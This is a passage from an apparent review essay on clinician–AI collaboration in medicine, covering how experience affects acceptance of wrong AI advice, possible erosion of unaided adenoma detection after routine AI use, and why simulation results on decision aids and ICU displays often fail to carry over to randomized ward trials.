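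The evidence on which clinicians follow wrong advice is more mixed. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted it better than their less experienced colleagues, getting 45.5% correct, and the small aneurysm study had a similar result. On the simulated ward, junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe doses about equally often. Perhaps those doses were so extreme that even the juniors recognized the danger, whereas a wrong mammogram category can mislead less experienced readers. The studies also define experience differently, by years, grade or specialty, which may explain some of the disagreement.

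If algorithm aversion is strongest among experts, they will reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. The published mammogram results don't show this, since experts and novices were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. But the results don't rule it out, because experts might do well on those cases even if they ignored the AI.

Only the simulated ward study measured who asks for help, and juniors asked far more often than seniors. A junior who is easier to mislead may therefore still be safe on a unit where a senior is available to call, but a confident senior doesn't have that protection. Experiments in which people answer alone at a computer can't detect this difference.

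### Skill after months of use

All of these comparisons treat a clinician's unaided ability as fixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 colonoscopy study that suggests this ability may decline once AI is in routine use. When doctors examined patients without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of them before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards.

Doctors who expect software to mark suspicious growths may search less carefully when it's switched off. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so the patients may have differed between them, or the doctors may have been busier or more tired in the later one. The drop in unaided detection also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because AI raised detection by about 9 to 14 points in two randomized trials. A doctor who has lost some unaided skill could still find more adenomas with the software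 than she used to find without it. Losing that skill is most dangerous when the software is unavailable or misses something.

None of the results in the first table come from retesting clinicians without AI after they had used it for months. Researchers could do this in intensive care by giving staff a set of written cases before the software is installed and an equally hard set a year later, and doing the same in units that never install it. The comparison units matter because staff and medical practice change over a year even without AI.

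### From simulation to the ward

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most measured short-term task performance and few measured what happened to patients. Nobody can say in general whether this makes AI look better or worse than it is. Physicians in the complex sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, and their decisions couldn't harm patients. At a bedside, they might check a recommendation more carefully because a mistake could kill, or less carefully because another patient was deteriorating. A colleague's objection might also stop an error, although the nurse's objections never did so on the simulated ward.

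New information displays for intensive care and anaesthesia have already moved from simulation to randomized trials. They mostly organize a patient's data rather than give advice, but they are also meant to improve decisions. Of 22 studies published by mid-2018, 12 found a significant improvement in the main outcome, but only one of the five randomized trials did. Displays of vital signs and laboratory results that had helped in simulation did not improve the main outcome in randomized trials.

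Some of that gap may be due to the weaker designs of the other studies, in which the effects of unrelated changes could be mistaken for benefits of the display. Realism probably matters too. A clinician in a simulation has one patient and knows that something is about to happen. On a ward, she may have several patients, most of whom are stable, and she may already know what the new display would tell her.

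The same display can help clinicians with one problem and not another, even in simulation. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment in which 20 anaesthetists looked after a mannequin, half of them with a new graphical display. Those with the display were faster to detect and treat myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. In another scenario, they were no faster to recognize a reaction to mismatched blood, because they didn't notice the parts of the display that could have revealed it. The designers then made those parts more prominent.

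*Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* reviewed 20 studies of systems that bring a patient's data together on one screen. Clinicians felt that they performed better and worked less hard with these systems than with paper records, but only 10% of the studies evaluated the systems in clinical settings.
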